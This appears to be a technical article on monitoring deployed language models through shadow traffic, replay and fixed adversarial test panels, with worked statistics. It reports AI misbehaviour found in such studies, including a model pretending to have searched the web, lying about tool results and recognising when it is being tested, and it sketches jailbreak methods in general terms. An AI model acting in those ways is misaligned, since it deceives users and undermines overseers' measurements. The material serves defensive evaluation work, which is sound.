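# Shadow testing, live sampling and logging to monitor attacks on deployed language models

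## What is monitored, and why tests before release are not enough

Companies offer large language models to the public through chat applications and to other businesses through programming interfaces. The operator of such a service has a policy that forbids some answers, such as instructions for building a weapon. Training and filters enforce the policy imperfectly, and some users work hard to get around them. Monitoring means measuring, while the service is running, how often forbidden answers get through and whether that rate is changing.

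In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) reviewed 87 papers and drew on three workshops for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. They found that good practice, validated methods and even a common vocabulary for monitoring were only beginning to form. They define monitoring as any measurement of a system that is at least partly in operation. Security monitoring, one of their six categories, covers a system's exposure to attack and misuse.

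### The path of one request

The model is one part of the system an operator monitors. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) also lists the prompts, safety policies, memory stores, tool interfaces, monitoring components and human operators as parts of the system. A change in almost any of these can alter how often a bad answer reaches a user.

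When a user types a question, the service puts a system prompt (the operator's standing instructions about the model's role and limits) in front of it and adds the earlier turns of the conversation. An input classifier then scores the text. This is a type of *safety classifier*, a model that scores requests or responses for harm while the service runs and may block them. Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*, the documentation for its Azure OpenAI service, describes classifiers for four categories of harm (hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm), each with four levels of severity. An optional classifier checks for attempts to make the model break its rules. If the prompt scores at a level that the filter blocks, the application gets an error instead of an answer.

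Otherwise the model writes an answer one fragment at a time, drawing each fragment at random with probabilities that depend on everything before it. Two users who send the same prompt may get different responses, and one of those may be a refusal. *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management* (Garcia-Lorite and Merino, 2026) therefore treats a response as a single draw from a distribution, and estimates that distribution by running the same prompt many times.

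While responding, the model may call tools, such as a web search or a customer's database, and the results go back into its input. Prompt injection occurs when the system treats an attacker's content as instructions, such as text planted in a web page that the model reads. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang distinguish this from jailbreaking, in which someone induces the model to violate its safety policies. The two overlap, but the main concern here is jailbreaking by the user.

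An output classifier scores the model's answer. When an application asks Microsoft's service for a complete answer, a blocked one normally comes back empty. With streaming, where text appears as the model writes it, the service sends segments until the classifier detects something, and by then the user may have read part of a forbidden answer. An operator who counts every blocked response as harmless will miss these partial answers. Operators can also easily miss an outage, because if the filter is down or too slow, the request still completes, unfiltered, with an ordinary success code and an error message in a field that the application has to check.

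Finally, the service delivers the response and writes a log entry. In *SAFESHIELD* (2026), a design for small language models, each stage from the input check to the output check adds its decision to a trace for that request. If a bad answer goes out, an operator can use the trace to see which stage let the request through.

Real services vary this path. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes separate monitors for requests and responses as standard for the most advanced models, but these monitors use extra computing power. According to *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, an earlier pair of classifiers added 23% to the computation. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* describes a replacement that adds about 1%. It uses a probe that needs little computation to check the model's internal activations on all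 traffic, and passes only suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier. The drawback for monitoring is that most exchanges never get a score from the stronger classifier.

### Refusals, violations, exploits and payloads

A *refusal* is a response in which the system declines the request, either because the model declines it or because a classifier blocks it. A *violation* is a response that provides something the operator's policy forbids. Most responses are neither. A refusal can be a mistake if the request was harmless, and an operator who monitors only violations will not notice when a filter has become too strict.

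An attack has two parts. The *payload* is the forbidden request, and the *exploit* is the wording or method that makes the model answer a request it would otherwise refuse. Suppose a publisher runs a chat assistant for readers of crime novels, and its policy forbids revealing the murderer in a new book. The assistant refuses when a reader asks for the name directly. The reader then asks for a letter in which the detective looks back on the case years later, and the assistant names the murderer in the letter. The payload is the request for the murderer's name, and the exploit is asking for it in a letter. The reader could also try to get the name by other means. If the operator teaches the assistant to protect only this name, the same exploit would still work for other novels.

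A *grader* is a model or person that labels stored responses afterwards to measure how often they broke the policy. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), a study from OpenAI, used a reasoning model as the grader and had it label only the final answer in each conversation. A safety classifier has to decide during the conversation, and its decision changes what the user gets. A grader can take longer and doesn't affect users. If an operator uses one model for both jobs, it will tend to miss the same violations both times, and the measured violation rate will be too low.

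### Three questions that are easy to confuse

All the worked examples concern an invented chat service that answers one million requests a day and produces about 20 violations per 100,000 requests, or 200 a day. These numbers are plausible. Williams and colleagues found that GPT-5.4's violation rates across nine categories of forbidden content ranged from 3.7 per 100,000 answers for self-harm to 110.2 for sexual content, with violence at 13.7 and harassment at 63.4. Refusals can be far more common than violations. Anthropic's earlier classifiers refused 0.38% of real traffic, which would mean 3,800 refusals a day for the invented service.

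The *attack success rate* measures how a system behaves under a given attack. It is the share of a given set of adversarial prompts that produce violations, so it is meaningful only for that set, and it also depends on the number of tries. If one prompt succeeds 2% of the time and the tries are independent, an attacker who sends it 50 times has a 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%, chance of succeeding at least once. One test in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for that model's release, accounts for this. It sets a budget of *n* attempts and passes the model only if it withstands all *n*.

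The *violation rate* measures how often violations occur in real use, as the number of violations per 100,000 responses in a stated population of traffic. The population matters because a rate for free accounts may not hold for business customers.

The two measures are related, but neither determines the other. Let *a* be the share of requests that carry an exploit, *s* the share of those that succeed, and *b* the violation rate among all other requests. The overall violation rate is then

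*v* = *a* × *s* + (1 − *a*) × *b*.

Suppose that 1,000 of the invented service's million daily requests carry an exploit and that 10% of them succeed. These attacks cause 100 of the day's 200 violations, and the other 100 come from ordinary requests that the model handled badly. If the number of attacks doubles and the system stays the same, violations rise to about 300 a day, or 30 per 100,000 requests. The same rise occurs if the number of attacks stays at 1,000 and the success rate doubles to 20%. A higher violation rate therefore does not by itself show that the system has weakened. The failure rate on test prompts and the violation rate in real traffic can even move in opposite directions. Williams and colleagues record that, between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, failures on a set of hard prompts about violent wrongdoing rose from 1.8% to 4.1%, while the rate in real traffic fell from 35.2 to 19.7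 per 100,000.

Operators also monitor whether either rate is changing, and why. *Refusal drift* is a change in how often the system refuses the same requests. *Traffic shift* is a change in what users send while the system stays the same. If a faulty update causes refusal drift, the operator can undo the update, but traffic shift needs a different remedy because the operator can't reverse a change in its users.

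### Why release tests leave the rates open

Tests before release measure attack success only for the attacks they contain. They are much weaker evidence of the violation rate and of change over time. OpenAI says that error rates on its set of difficult conversations are "not representative of average production traffic", and it runs those tests on the model alone, without the live service's classifiers and other safeguards.

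Tests before release would miss some problems even if nothing changed after launch. Violations are rare, so a small test on ordinary requests will usually find none. At a rate of 20 per 100,000, a sample of 1,000 has an 82% chance of containing no violations. Models can also often distinguish tests from real use. When Williams and colleagues had a model classify transcripts, it labelled at least 98.9% of those from each group of conventional tests as tests, compared with about 5% of real conversations. If a model behaves better in tests, the results will underestimate the rate of violations in real use.

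After launch, attackers adapt. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang describe an adversary who submits many queries and adjusts each one based on the earlier answers, which a fixed test set cannot do. OpenAI made its fixed set with attacker models instructed to defeat earlier GPT models, and, as expected, the earlier models did worse on it than GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI credits Astra's robustness training, but at least part of the gap may come from the attacks having been designed against the earlier models. OpenAI also ran a harder and more realistic test, using attackers that change their approach over several turns, but it could only use the attackers it had before launch. Users keep inventing new attacks, and existing detectors may catch fewer of them.

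The mix of users also changes. New applications, world events, school terms and newly connected tools bring different requests. Williams and colleagues found that, for the median category of violation or other misbehaviour, the rate varied more during one model's time in service than from one model to the next. A rate that was accurate at launch could be well off some weeks later, even if the model has not changed.

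During each model's run, OpenAI updated the system prompt and made other adjustments, which weakens that comparison but is also a reason to monitor. Operators make such changes all the time. In *SAFESHIELD*, the moderation rules are in a configuration file outside the model so that an operator can revise them without retraining. OpenAI adjusts its safeguards after launch and applies a stricter boundary for cybersecurity requests to accounts it considers higher risk, so two users of GPT-6 Astra may face different systems on the same day. A business that builds on another company's model has less control. In workshops that Rao and colleagues report, participants said it was difficult to adapt to vendors' rapid releases.

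Release tests are still useful because they catch foreseeable failures before they harm anyone. Garcia-Lorite and Merino defend them for roughly that reason, but hold that exhaustive testing is infeasible and that validation has to continue in use. Using real conversations instead of invented ones can also improve forecasts made before release.

### Where the evidence comes from

Such a forecast uses real conversations in the form of *shadow traffic*, copies of real requests sent to a system whose answers no user sees. The operator can send the copies as the requests arrive, or store them and run them later through a chosen model or filter, which is called *replay*. Shadow traffic shows how a new model or filter would treat the requests people send now, but not how people would change their requests in response to the new system's answers.

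The operator can also send its own adversarial test prompts through the live service. Some of these should form a *fixed panel*, an unchanging set run at regular intervals. Because the prompts stay the same, a clear change in the results suggests that the system has changed, rather than users' behavior. The panel cannot measure how common attacks are in real use or detect exploits that it doesn't include.

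To measure the violation rate itself, the operator has to sample live requests and have a grader label the responses. These labels are the only direct evidence of what users received, but the operator cannot tell from them alone whether a change came from the system or from its users. They are also slow to gather. In the invented service, a grader would have to read an average of 5,000 randomly chosen responses to find each violation.

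## Running a new model or filter on copies of real requests

An operator can test a new model or filter on copies of real requests, called shadow traffic, before deploying it. *Tutorial on Flow-Based Network Traffic Classification Using Machine Learning* (2026) describes this as usually the first step in deploying a model. A canary release may follow, in which the new model handles a small share of real traffic and the operator increases that share if early results are good. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a longer sequence for safety-critical systems, in which offline tests and replay come before shadow mode, and full release comes only after the operator has tested monitoring and rollback. The order matters because shadow testing can expose forbidden answers before the new model's output reaches users.

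### The procedure

The operator first excludes traffic that contracts or privacy settings rule out, and may also exclude some for technical reasons. It then draws user messages at random from the rest. For each one, it keeps the conversation up to and including that message, which Williams and colleagues call the prefix, and discards everything after it. Because the selection is random, the operator can use the share of violations among the new answers to forecast the violation rate.

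Next, the new system answers the last message in each prefix, either live or in a later replay, and the operator logs the answer. The system prompt, sampling settings and tools should match the live service as closely as possible. The operator also has to decide whether to include the safety classifiers. For its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), OpenAI used this method to test the model alone. It estimated that about 0.056% of answers might violate its harassment policy, and expected a lower rate in the full service.

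A new filter is easier to test than a new model because the live model's answer already exists. The filter only has to score the exchange and log whether it would have blocked it. But if the current filter stopped a request before the model answered, the new filter has no answer to score.

A single grader then labels the old and new answers, with the system's name removed. The operator has to freeze the grader's instructions and underlying model before the comparison starts, or a change in the grader will look like a change in the system. OpenAI ran into this problem with its set of hard prompts. It had changed its graders since GPT-5's release, so it had to recalculate that model's scores before comparing them with later ones.

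The operator compares the labels pair by pair and records a forecast for each category of violation. If it releases the new system, it runs the same grader on live responses to check the forecasts. Without this check, the operator can't know how far to trust the next forecast.

### Comparing the answers in pairs

Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, propose a simple measure of how much an update changes a system's behavior:

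*D* = Pr[*g*_old(*x*) ≠ *g*_new(*x*)].

Here *x* is a request drawn from the traffic and *g* is the type of outcome, such as an answer, a refusal or a referral to a person. *D* is the share of requests whose outcome changes. Abbas and colleagues note that a change may be an improvement rather than a failure. *D* also does not count a change in the content of an answer if the type stays the same. The operator therefore also needs a grader's labels and has to count the changes in each direction.

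Suppose the invented service replays 500,000 requests through its current model and a candidate, and the grader finds the following:

| | New model violates | New model does not |
|---|---|---|
| **Old model violates** | 40 | 60 |
| **Old model does not** | 90 | 499,810 |

The old model produced 100 violations, or 20 per 100,000 requests, and the new one produced 130, or 26 per 100,000. The outcome changed for 150 requests, so *D* is 0.03%. Of these, 90 became violations and 60 stopped being violations, a difference of 30. If the two models were equally prone to violations, the changes would split about evenly, and the difference would have a standard error of √150, or about 12. The observed difference is 2.4 standard errors, and one that large would arise by chance about 1.4% of the time. With two separate samples of the same size, the standard error would be √(100 + 130), or about 15, so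 the same difference would be only 2 standard errors. Running both models on the same requests removes the noise that arises when one sample happens to contain harder requests.

Much of the remaining disagreement may be due to chance, because a model samples its answers randomly. The operator can measure this by running the old model twice on the same requests. If the two runs disagree on 110 requests, about 55 each way, most of the 150 changes would have happened without the update.

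When an operator has picked out requests that went wrong, comparing a new model's answers with the stored ones can overstate the improvement. Suppose an exploit works 10% of the time, and the operator collects 100 conversations in which it worked. If it replays them through the same model, about 10 will produce violations, and an unchanged system will seem to have fixed 90% of the problem. The operator can avoid this error by generating fresh answers from the old model and using those for the comparison instead.

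### Copying live or replaying later

Live copying takes more computing power than replay, at least for a model. Sending every request to a second model of the same size roughly doubles the bill, so most operators would copy only a sample. In the invented service, a 5% sample is 50,000 requests a day, which would yield about 10 violations. Replay can run on idle machines, and the operator can put the same requests through several candidates, or through one candidate several times. A filter, however, can take less computing power to test live. Anthropic's probe needs little because it reads activations that the live model has already computed. To replay it on stored text, the operator has to run the guarded model over that text again.

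Live copies are always current and run against the same web pages, databases and documents as the original requests. In a replay a month later, half of these may have changed. Stored requests also go out of date as users' habits change. Because violation rates can vary a good deal while a single model is in service, Williams and colleagues concluded that they would probably have done better to replay only the most recent traffic.

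Replay is harder on privacy grounds because it requires storage. Some business customers have a zero data retention contract, under which the operator keeps no prompts or responses after processing them. The operator cannot replay that traffic, but it may be able to copy it live and keep only counts if the contract allows the extra processing. Removing personal details from stored conversations helps protect privacy but can distort the results. OpenAI suspected that this step made its grader report too many fabricated facts in the GPT-5.5 tests, possibly to a different extent for each of the two models compared.

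Under either method, a shadow model with working tools would try to repeat real actions, such as cancelling an order when a user asks the assistant to do so. The operator can restrict tools to reading data, return the results recorded from the original conversation, or have another model generate plausible results. Each of these makes the test less like the real service.

Live copying is usually the better choice for a filter, because a filter takes little compute to run and takes no actions. For a model, replay is safer and more flexible, and a short live run just before release can catch what has changed since the requests were stored. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends shadow runs for high-risk uses and, where a feature directly influences what users do, a limited release with stopping criteria set in advance.

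### How well replay predicted real violation rates

Williams and colleagues tested how well replay forecasts what a model will do after release. They used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, including about 700,000 with GPT-5.4 and 200,000 with each of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. A GPT-5 grader labelled 20 categories of unwanted behavior. Eleven were forbidden or harmful content, such as hate or advice on self-harm, and most of the other nine were forms of deception, such as inventing a tool's results.

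The team made the forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 in hindsight. For GPT-5.4, it registered forecasts on March 6, 2026, before the model's release. It then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on April 20, after the release but one day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes.

The first comparison was between replay and OpenAI's usual test, a set of real conversations chosen because earlier models had handled them badly. Over the three releases, the real rate for a content category changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. Replay predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them (92%) and the usual test in 7 (54%). Three of the usual test's six misses were for extremism, where no model failed on any of the test conversations, so the test gave no direction. Excluding those three cases narrows replay's lead considerably, to 9 out of 10 against 7 out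 of 10. When smaller changes are included, replay was right in 20 of 27 cases and the usual test in 16.

Replay also estimates the rate of violations, which the difficult conversations do not give directly. According to *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), OpenAI's summary of the study, the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. If the invented service forecast 20 violations per 100,000 with that accuracy, there would be an even chance that the real rate was between about 13 and 30. OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure behavior that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages, which would be five messages a day in the invented service.

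A harder comparison was with the assumption that each rate stays where it was under the previous model. The team scored both sets of forecasts by how surprising they made the real outcome. If a forecast gives a rate *p*, and the grader then finds *K* cases in *N* responses, the score is

−[*K* log *p* + (*N* − *K*) log(1 − *p*)] / *N*,

and lower is better. Replay scored better than the assumption of no change in 11 of the 20 categories for GPT-5.4, but slightly worse on average (*p* = 0.66 for the hypothesis that it would do better). Three common or badly predicted categories dominate that average: fabricated facts, lying about tools and calculator hacking. Against the difficult conversations, replay scored better in 6 of 9 categories. That result reached *p* = 0.047, but only in an analysis that the team corrected after seeing the outcomes, so Williams and colleagues do not treat it as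 confirmation. The March forecasts, the only ones made before release, did not significantly beat either alternative.

Williams and colleagues point out that many of GPT-5.4's rates hardly changed, which favors the assumption of no change. Among the 11 categories that did change by a factor of at least 1.5, replay was closer than that assumption in 8. Before release, however, an operator doesn't know which categories will change that much, only which forecasts differ from the current rate. In the published figures for GPT-5.4, eight forecasts differed from GPT-5.2's real rate by a factor of at least 1.5, and the rate then moved in the predicted direction in five of them. A forecast of a large change is therefore weak evidence that violations are about to fall, but it is a good reason to read the simulated answers in that category before release.

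The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, where the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had performed a search. Replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. The previous model's rate of 11.0 would have been a better guess. Calculator hacking is also the best evidence for checking simulated answers for new kinds of misbehavior, as well as counting known ones. It first appeared with GPT-5.1, when nobody was looking for it, and an automated search for unfamiliar misbehavior later found it in simulated GPT-5.1 answers. This is only one case, and the behavior was fairly common.

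### Where the errors came from

A forecast can be wrong because the test setup differs from the live service, or because users send different requests to the new model. To separate the two, the team replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations through GPT-5.4. Call the resulting rate the *rerun* rate. Then

forecast / real = (forecast / rerun) × (rerun / real).

The forecast and the rerun use the same model and test setup, so the first factor shows the effect of changed requests. The rerun and the real rate come from the same model and population of requests, so the second factor shows the effect of the setup. Suppose the invented service forecasts 24 violations per 100,000, the rerun gives 20 and the real rate is 30. Changed requests made the forecast too high by a factor of 1.2, and the setup made it too low by a factor of 1.5. These errors partly cancelled, leaving the forecast at 0.8 times the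 real rate, so an operator who checked only the total error would think the setup was more accurate than it is.

For GPT-5.4, the largest errors came mostly from the setup. With a perfect setup, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that they generated answers with different software from the live service, and they say they have since fixed this. If they are right, replay should become more accurate without any new method. But the models in the study were closely related, and they warn that the results do not show how accurate replay would be for a model that can do something quite new.

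Errors in the simulation matter less when both the old and new models go through it. GPT-5.2's real harassment rate was 56.0 per 100,000, but the simulation estimated 37.6 for GPT-5.2 and 36.5 for GPT-5.4. An operator who compared GPT-5.4's simulated rate with GPT-5.2's real rate would have expected harassment to fall by about a third. Comparing the two simulated rates would have suggested almost no change, which is closer to the actual rise to 63.4. In the GPT-5.5 tests, OpenAI still found differences between real and simulated GPT-5.4 answers, and reported "significant biases" in some estimates.

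The forecasts also apply only to the traffic that the team could use. The team excluded temporary chats, employees, business accounts, the API, the coding tool Codex, and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve models. Conversations with attached files were missing for technical reasons. These omissions are acceptable for most purposes, but they leave a serious gap in monitoring attacks. Someone who plans to misuse a model has good reason to use a temporary chat or opt out of data sharing, and automated attacks would normally go through the API. An operator should at least estimate what share of known past attacks came through channels whose traffic it cannot replay.

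The team also replayed only one answer per conversation. In early experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the estimates. That is plausible for ordinary users, but a stored conversation cannot show how an attacker would have adapted to the new model's refusals. Long tasks raise a similar problem, because a series of permitted steps can add up to a forbidden result, and a grader that checks only the final answer may miss it. In writing about safeguards for models that work for long periods, OpenAI holds that an evaluation should reflect the length of real sequences of actions as well as their mix.

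### Simulated tools and models that recognize tests

Coding agents are the hardest to test by replay, because one task can involve hundreds of tool calls that depend on files and services outside the conversation. Giving an unreleased model access to the live systems could cause the damage the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues instead had a second language model write the tools' responses, and tried this on roughly 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees.

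The team gave this simulator the original session, so that an identical command could return an identical result. They also gave it a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool calls and responses, and read-only access to network services. To test realism, they showed a judge model a real and a simulated continuation of the same session and asked which was real. It picked the simulated one as real 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these resources and 49.5% when it had all of them, where 50% is chance. When the team replayed GPT-5.4's sessions through GPT-5.4, the rates of misbehavior were also close to those in the real sessions. The judge and the simulator were both built on GPT-5.4, so a different or stronger model might detect differences that this judge missed.

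Realism also matters because models can often tell tests from real use. In the team's transcript test, GPT-5.2 labelled 5.12% of simulated conversations as tests, compared with 5.38% of real ones and 98.9% to 100% of conventional tests. Its reasoning suggested that it relied mostly on obvious features of format, such as exam-style questions. The team also searched the model's private reasoning for remarks that someone might be overseeing or grading it. These appeared in 0.076% of simulated conversations, 0.12% of real ones, and over 60% of both groups of conventional alignment tests.

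These figures are for GPT-5.2, and later models may be better at noticing small differences. Transformer, a publication that covers AI, reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra mentioned being under evaluation much more often than its predecessor. Apollo Research, which tested Astra before release, concluded that the low rates of misbehavior in its tests were therefore not substantial evidence about the model either way. This strengthens the case for using replay over invented scenarios, but an operator should repeat the detection test with each new model instead of relying on the 5% figure.

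### Replay without private data

Outside auditors and businesses about to launch their first service have no company traffic to replay, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Its users got free access to ChatGPT models in return for agreeing to publication. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these conversations through each of three GPT-5 models. Forecasts based on WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private data. The WildChat forecasts correctly identified which of two models would do better in a category 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

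Auditors also usually can't see a model's private reasoning, which the graders used to detect deception. Without it, the average error for those categories rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, a difference that could be due to chance.

*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the test to five OpenAI models and examined the failures more closely. In that study, 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate, which is accurate enough to tell a common problem from a rare one but far too coarse to detect a doubling in the rate. WildChat prompts elicited calculator hacking from GPT-5.1 at about its real rate, even though the behavior doesn't appear in conversations from 2023. But errors were about 37 times larger for the six categories most closely tied to tool use than for the rest. About two thirds of the conversations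 in the sample have no more than two user messages, and 3% consist only of a greeting.

Sheahan and Carroll also ran 10,000 of the conversations through 15 models from four companies and had GPT-5.4 judge the answers. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, an Anthropic auditing tool that uses invented scenarios, and the two methods ranked them almost identically (a rank correlation of 0.97). Sheahan and Carroll acknowledge that an OpenAI judge may favor OpenAI's models. They are also unsure whether the agreement means that ordinary conversations reveal serious risks or that Petri's overall scores mostly reflect ordinary faults.

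### Anthropic's shadow run of a new filter

Anthropic tested its new classifiers for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026. *Constitutional Classifiers++* describes this run, in which the system flagged 0.05% of requests.

The system works in two stages: the probe screens everything, and the stronger classifier scores only what the probe passes on. For those exchanges, the final score combines the two:

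*z*_final = 0.55 × *z*_probe + 0.45 × *z*_classifier.

Because the first stage passes exchanges to the second stage rather than refusing them, the operator can set its threshold low and accept many false alarms. In the shadow run, the probe passed on about 5.5% of traffic. In the invented service, that would be 55,000 exchanges a day, and the combined score would flag 500 of them, or about one in 110. An earlier two-stage version ran a small language model on all traffic as its first stage, which took about 77% of the system's computation. The probe adds almost no computation, which is the main reason the new version needs only about an eighth of the computing power.

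The flag rate does not measure harmful exchanges that the probe missed. During a shadow run, an operator can check for these with little extra compute by also sending the second classifier a small random sample of the traffic the probe did not flag.

Anthropic compares the 0.05% with 0.38% for its earlier system, but the two figures measure different things. The older figure comes from *Constitutional Classifiers*, in which Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) ran their system on 5,000 randomly chosen conversations from Claude.ai, the company's chat service. Adding the classifiers raised the share of refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. The standard error is √(0.0038 × 0.9962 / 5,000), or about 0.09 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.21 to 0.55 percentage points. The increase is also a net figure, so it could mean 19 new refusals, or 25 new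 ones and 6 that disappeared because the model happened to answer the second time. A table pairing each conversation's results with and without the classifiers would show which of these happened.

The two systems also guarded different models at different times, and the earlier one covered only chemical weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers++* gives a closer comparison with Anthropic's later version of the old design, which refused 0.073% of live traffic, and with two intermediate designs, which refused 0.038% and 0.036%. The new system refuses about a third less traffic than that later version, not 87% less as the comparison with 0.38% implies. It refuses slightly more than the intermediate designs did. The case for it depends on its low cost and its results against human attackers, which Anthropic measured separately.

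A flag rate is also not a false positive rate, which is the share of harmless exchanges that a filter flags. Let *q* be the share of exchanges that are really harmful, *t* the share of those that the filter flags, and *e* the false positive rate. The flag rate is

*f* = *q* × *t* + (1 − *q*) × *e*.

Suppose a new filter that covers all forbidden content flags 500 of the invented service's million daily exchanges, and 200 of the million are harmful. If 150 of the flags are correct, the filter catches three quarters of the harmful exchanges and its false positive rate is 0.035%. If only 20 are correct, it misses 90% of the harmful exchanges and its false positive rate is 0.048%. The flag rate is 0.05% in both cases, so the operator can't use it to tell them apart. It does limit the false positive rate, which can hardly exceed 0.05% when so few exchanges are harmful. To measure how well the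 filter works, the operator has to label a sample of the flagged exchanges, and a sample of the others to find what the filter missed.

A rise in blocking can mean that a filter is stopping more attacks, more harmless requests, or both. OpenAI reported that the cybersecurity safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol blocked about ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of earlier models, and that they could also interfere with harmless users. Without labels for the blocked requests, nobody can tell how much of the increase came from harmless ones.

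An unlabelled shadow run is enough to catch a filter that is far too strict. The prototype filter that Sharma, Tong and colleagues built for their contest with human attackers refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic. An operator can tell from that rate alone that the filter is unusable, and it is much better to learn this from a log than from users' complaints.

A shadow run also doesn't test whether a filter blocks the answers it flags, because flags have no effect during the run. In the same contest, a programming error let participants receive up to 128 more tokens (the pieces of text a model generates) after the classifier had flagged an answer. A shadow run would have recorded those flags as successes. To test blocking, the operator has to switch the filter on, first for its own test prompts and then for a small share of real traffic.

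## Sending adversarial test prompts through the production system

Copied traffic contains few attacks. A 5% sample of the hypothetical service's traffic would include about 50 of its 1,000 daily attacks, and the mix of attacks would change from day to day. An operator that writes its own adversarial prompts can run as many as it likes and repeat the same ones for months.

### A fixed panel and a refreshed set

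The fixed panel can show that the system has changed, but not how well it withstands newer attacks. To test that, the operator needs a second set of prompts, refreshed to follow the attacks people are using now. Abbas and colleagues likewise recommend testing each update on both a persistent set and a fresh one. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025), a benchmark for jailbreak detectors, adds that successful jailbreaks spread as people share them.

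*Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (2026) compares a good security benchmark to a consumer price index, for which statisticians update the basket of goods as buying habits change. An operator who updates a test set likewise has to separate the effect of new attacks from the effect of changes to the system. Suppose the August test set succeeds 8% of the time against August's system, and the September set succeeds 14% of the time against September's. If the September set succeeds 13% of the time against August's system, new attacks account for five of the six added points, and changes to the system account for one. The operator can make this comparison only if the old version is still available.

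Software can do much of the refreshing. The method in *Jailbreak Distillation* (2025) runs existing attack programs on each newly added model and selects a new set of prompts from the results. But, as with OpenAI's fixed set, the results can overstate how well models resist attacks that were not designed against them. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) therefore set a rule against testing any model used to create the attacks, although they found one overlap after running the tests.

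### What to put in the panel

The invented service could build its panel from 50 payloads and collect four answers to each prompt:

| Group | Prompts | Answers per run | Normal result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct harmful requests | 50 | 200 | Nearly all refusals |
| Paraphrases, two per payload | 100 | 400 | Nearly all refusals |
| Known exploits, six per payload | 300 | 1,200 | 10% violations |
| Harmless look-alikes | 100 | 400 | Nearly all answers |

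If direct requests start to succeed, something basic has broken, such as a filter. The test set also includes paraphrases because a model may refuse one wording and answer another. In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested five models on 370 harmful requests, each in five forms, including a paraphrase and a Chinese translation. Depending on the model, 5.4% to 13.0% of the requests got a safe answer in the original wording but an unsafe one in at least one other form. No form was consistently the most dangerous. On average, testing one form found about 53% of the requests that a model answered unsafely in at least one of the five, and testing three found about 85%. This is a reasonable argument for using three wordings per payload, though three of the four alternative forms came from the same Chinese translation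 software, so other kinds of rewording might reveal more.

Some harmless prompts resemble forbidden requests, such as a question about how to kill a frozen computer program, but should be answered. If a test set left them out, a system that refused everything would get a perfect score. When Zhou and colleagues reworded 250 such prompts, 6% to 18% of them went from being answered to being refused. Anthropic tests its models on both harmful and benign requests.

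To choose payloads, Maple and colleagues ran about 12,000 public test prompts on 12 models. They kept those that drew an unsafe answer from at least two models, and ranked these by how many models answered safely. Two reviewers then chose 24 prompts for each of 11 hazards. The filter removes requests that no model will answer, and the ranking favors those that most models refuse, so that an exploit has refusals to overcome.

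The team sent each of the resulting 264 prompts to eight open-weight models, both directly and inside known exploits. The exploits raised the share of unsafe answers from 11.08% to 18.65%. But three of the five larger models gave fewer unsafe answers to the exploits than to the direct requests. Maple and colleagues suggest that these models may be responding to the features of the jailbreak rather than its content when they refuse. An operator can check this by putting harmless requests into the same exploits. If the system refuses those too, it is probably reacting to the exploit's wording, and a new wording may get through.

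### How many prompts and answers

With 1,200 answers to exploit prompts and a success rate of 10%, the standard error of that rate is at most √(0.1 × 0.9 / 1,200), or 0.87 percentage points. The difference between two runs has a standard error of about 1.2 points. A change must be about 2.8 of these standard errors, or 3.4 points, to have an 80% chance of being detected at the usual 5% significance level. A single run would usually reveal a rise from 10% to 13.4%, but not a rise to 11%. Comparing one week of daily runs with the previous week's reduces the detectable change to about 1.3 points.

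For this comparison, 300 prompts with four answers each are about as good as 1,200 prompts with one answer each, because both runs use the same prompts. More prompts are better for drawing conclusions about requests outside the panel. The six exploit prompts that share a payload are not independent evidence about those requests, so the operator should calculate the uncertainty in these conclusions by resampling whole payloads, keeping the prompts that share a payload together.

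Repeating each prompt a few times is still useful, because a single answer can mislead. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent 876 harmful prompts to four small models at four temperatures (a setting that controls how random the answers are), five times at each. For one of the models, a single answer matched the majority of the five 98.7% of the time at temperature 0 and 90.3% at temperature 1. Larsen recommends more samples at higher temperatures. Testers should record the share of answers that are violations as well as the majority result, because the majority would still be refusals if an exploit's success rate rose from 10% to 40%.

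The choice of prompts matters as much as their number. Suppose a weakening of the system raises the log-odds of success equally for every prompt. For a prompt that succeeds with probability *p*, the change in *p* is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), while the noise in a single answer is √(*p*(1 − *p*)). The ratio of the change to the noise is therefore proportional to √(*p*(1 − *p*)), which is highest when *p* is 50%. Detecting the same weakening takes about 25 times as many answers with a prompt that succeeds 1% of the time as with one that succeeds 50% of the time.

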